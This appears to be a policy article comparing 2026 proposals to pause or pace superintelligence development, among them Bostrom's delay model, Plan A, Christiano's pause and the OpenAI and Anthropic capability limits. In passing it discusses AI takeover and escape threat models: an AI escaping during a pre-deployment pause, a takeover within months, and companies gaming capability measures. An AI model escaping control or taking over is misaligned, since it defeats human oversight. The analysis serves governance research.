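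The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, but the actual rate is about 0.76%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are not old. At that rate, and with a 20% risk from AI, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 in the model. Someone who accepts Bostrom's moral premise could therefore still support delaying superintelligence from 2027 to 2029.

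Bostrom recommends moving "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of his model, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to make moderate progress until someone has built AGI, because researchers can't study the system itself before then. He then expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by perhaps a year of fast progress, before the easy discoveries run out. In some versions, the best policy also includes speeding up development before AGI so that this period of faster safety progress starts sooner.

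This advice requires a company to hold AGI securely without using it for much. A pause before deployment would not help if the AI could escape, if thieves could copy it, or if the company used it to build a successor in the meantime.

The moral premise has drawn more criticism than the arithmetic. Besides a long life, many people alive today want their children to thrive, humanity to survive and the world to remain one they understand. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, since young people also love parents who need a cure soon. His argument doesn't cover concern for humanity's survival. Critics also point out that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

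Counting future people makes waiting much easier to justify. If they mattered in total as much as everyone alive now, the yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting would halve, and many people would give them far more weight. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper, which did count them, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He leaves a new analysis that counts future people for later work, and says the model doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

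He also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where outsiders see less of it. A short moratorium might become permanent. None of these objections depends on his moral premise, so people who reject the 97% figure still have to answer them.

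### The proposals of 2026

The table compares six proposals made between July and early December 2026. The last column is a rough judgement of how soon each could take effect if everyone who had to agree to it did so promptly.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: US pacing | Computing power for AI research, or which AI may help with it | The US government, using outside auditors | Before the end of 2027 |
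| AI Futures Project: Plan A | AI's abilities everywhere, under a rising ceiling | The US and China, inspecting each other | About 2029 |
| Paul Christiano: pause | Development of more advanced AI | Companies acting together, or governments | Before the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman: shared limits | How far AI exceeds human ability | Each company, at first | Before the end of 2027, as a promise |
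| Jared Kaplan: shared measures | AI improving itself without human oversight | Companies, perhaps with outside evaluators | Before the end of 2027, as a promise |
| Andy Burnham: Manchester Compact | AI that people can't control | Governments that sign | By 2029 |

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could begin slowing AI development with almost no preparation. The simplest option would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training new models. A longer-lasting version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Another option would let companies use an AI to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself might accept this rule, since they would expect it to change little.

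The project's preferred option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach 40% after 17 months. If pacing extended the dangerous period to 30 months, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6% a month to keep the same total. Nobody can measure these risks that precisely, and the project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

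Plan A covers the whole world and lasts much longer. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends this plan, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group expects the governments to trace 98.5% of chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

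The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so Plan A could hardly begin before 2028. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the plan's decision point in 2028 or 2029. That timing made sense when the scenario's default date for superintelligence was 2030. If a SAR arrives in 2027, the United States would need to slow its own AI development first to keep Plan A possible. Kokotajlo favours regulating at home before inviting China to join.

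Chip accumulation is also worst under Plan A, where computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought calculates that if the deal broke down, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040, when a process that would have taken a year could take less than a day. To deter cheating, each country could destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that either would do it, since China could punish an American violation only by losing its own data centres too. Forethought leans towards limiting chip production first and letting software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later much more easily than they can destroy them.

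Another critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan describes inspection and deterrence in detail but has no procedures for making decisions. This matters because the two governments would have to keep agreeing on how far to raise the ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a simpler deal that halts dangerous advances and lets people keep using today's safe applications. Countries would have less to negotiate each year but would gain less from staying in the agreement.

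In November, Christiano made a more urgent call for a pause. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace, and wants the pause to last until alignment and security are much better. Companies could stop training new models within days. The obstacle is agreeing on a pause, because no company wants to stop while its rivals continue, and people would probably argue about when alignment and security had improved enough to resume.

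On 30 November, Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Because the limits concern how far AI gets ahead of people, they might not delay a SAR at all, depending on where companies set the first limit.

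Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to each of the $N$ words that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

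A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Each company would promise not to go below a set perplexity until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit on perplexity alone might have missed the speed-up that reasoning models brought OpenAI in 2024.

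Neither company has to let outsiders enforce such a promise, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for outside evaluators to monitor figures such as how Anthropic divides its computing power. In a June blueprint for federal law, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not left to any one company. Voluntary limits could start sooner than a law, but a company that was falling behind could drop them.

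Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement between governments called the "Manchester Compact", according to his office's 30 November statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so even a quick agreement would leave almost no time to put it into practice before the end of 2027. It could have an effect by 2029, mainly if it led the United States and China to accept inspections.

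### Delay now or at the threshold

A slowdown could begin immediately or when AI reaches a set level of ability. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start by about the time AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. Before November, some of its members thought starting immediately was clearly good and others thought it neutral or only slightly good, but they agreed that it would make sense if the Automated Coder were very near. They now expect a SAR, a later milestone, in 2027, so by their own reasoning there is little difference between starting now and waiting for the Automated Coder.

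A month of delay at the threshold of superintelligence probably allows more useful safety work than a month earlier on, because researchers can study AI that resembles the dangerous systems and use it to help with their work. The United States can also delay for only about a year before China catches up, which is a reason to save the delay for this period. Fixed limits on computing power that start early instead add most of their delay while AI is still fairly weak.

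A pause set to begin at a capability threshold can also start too late, because people may not notice when the threshold is met. Anthropic may have taken almost four months to recognise that it had met its own threshold for faster research. By the time everyone agrees that an Automated Coder exists, companies may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind. A pause that starts now still requires agreement, but it doesn't depend on measuring capabilities correctly.

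Suppose a month of safety work at the threshold is worth three months of work today. Waiting until the threshold to pause is then better only if that later pause is more than a third as likely as a pause now. A government with auditors in place and a law ready could probably meet that condition, but one that has only announced a threshold might not.

Poor security makes the choice harder. Pausing early would normally use up some of the American lead, but if companies improved their security during the pause, they could end it with a larger lead.

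*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends building up the government's ability to regulate AI now and delaying restrictions until the need is clear. That would work well if humans continue to do most AI research until the 2030s. But if Lifland's dates are right, officials have about a year to hire experts, gain access to the companies and decide what to measure.

All members of the AI Futures Project support starting a moderate slowdown now as a trial, for example by reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety research. This would delay superintelligence only slightly, but it would give auditors practice inside the companies and show which rules companies can evade. A government could then impose a full pause in days instead of spending months designing one.
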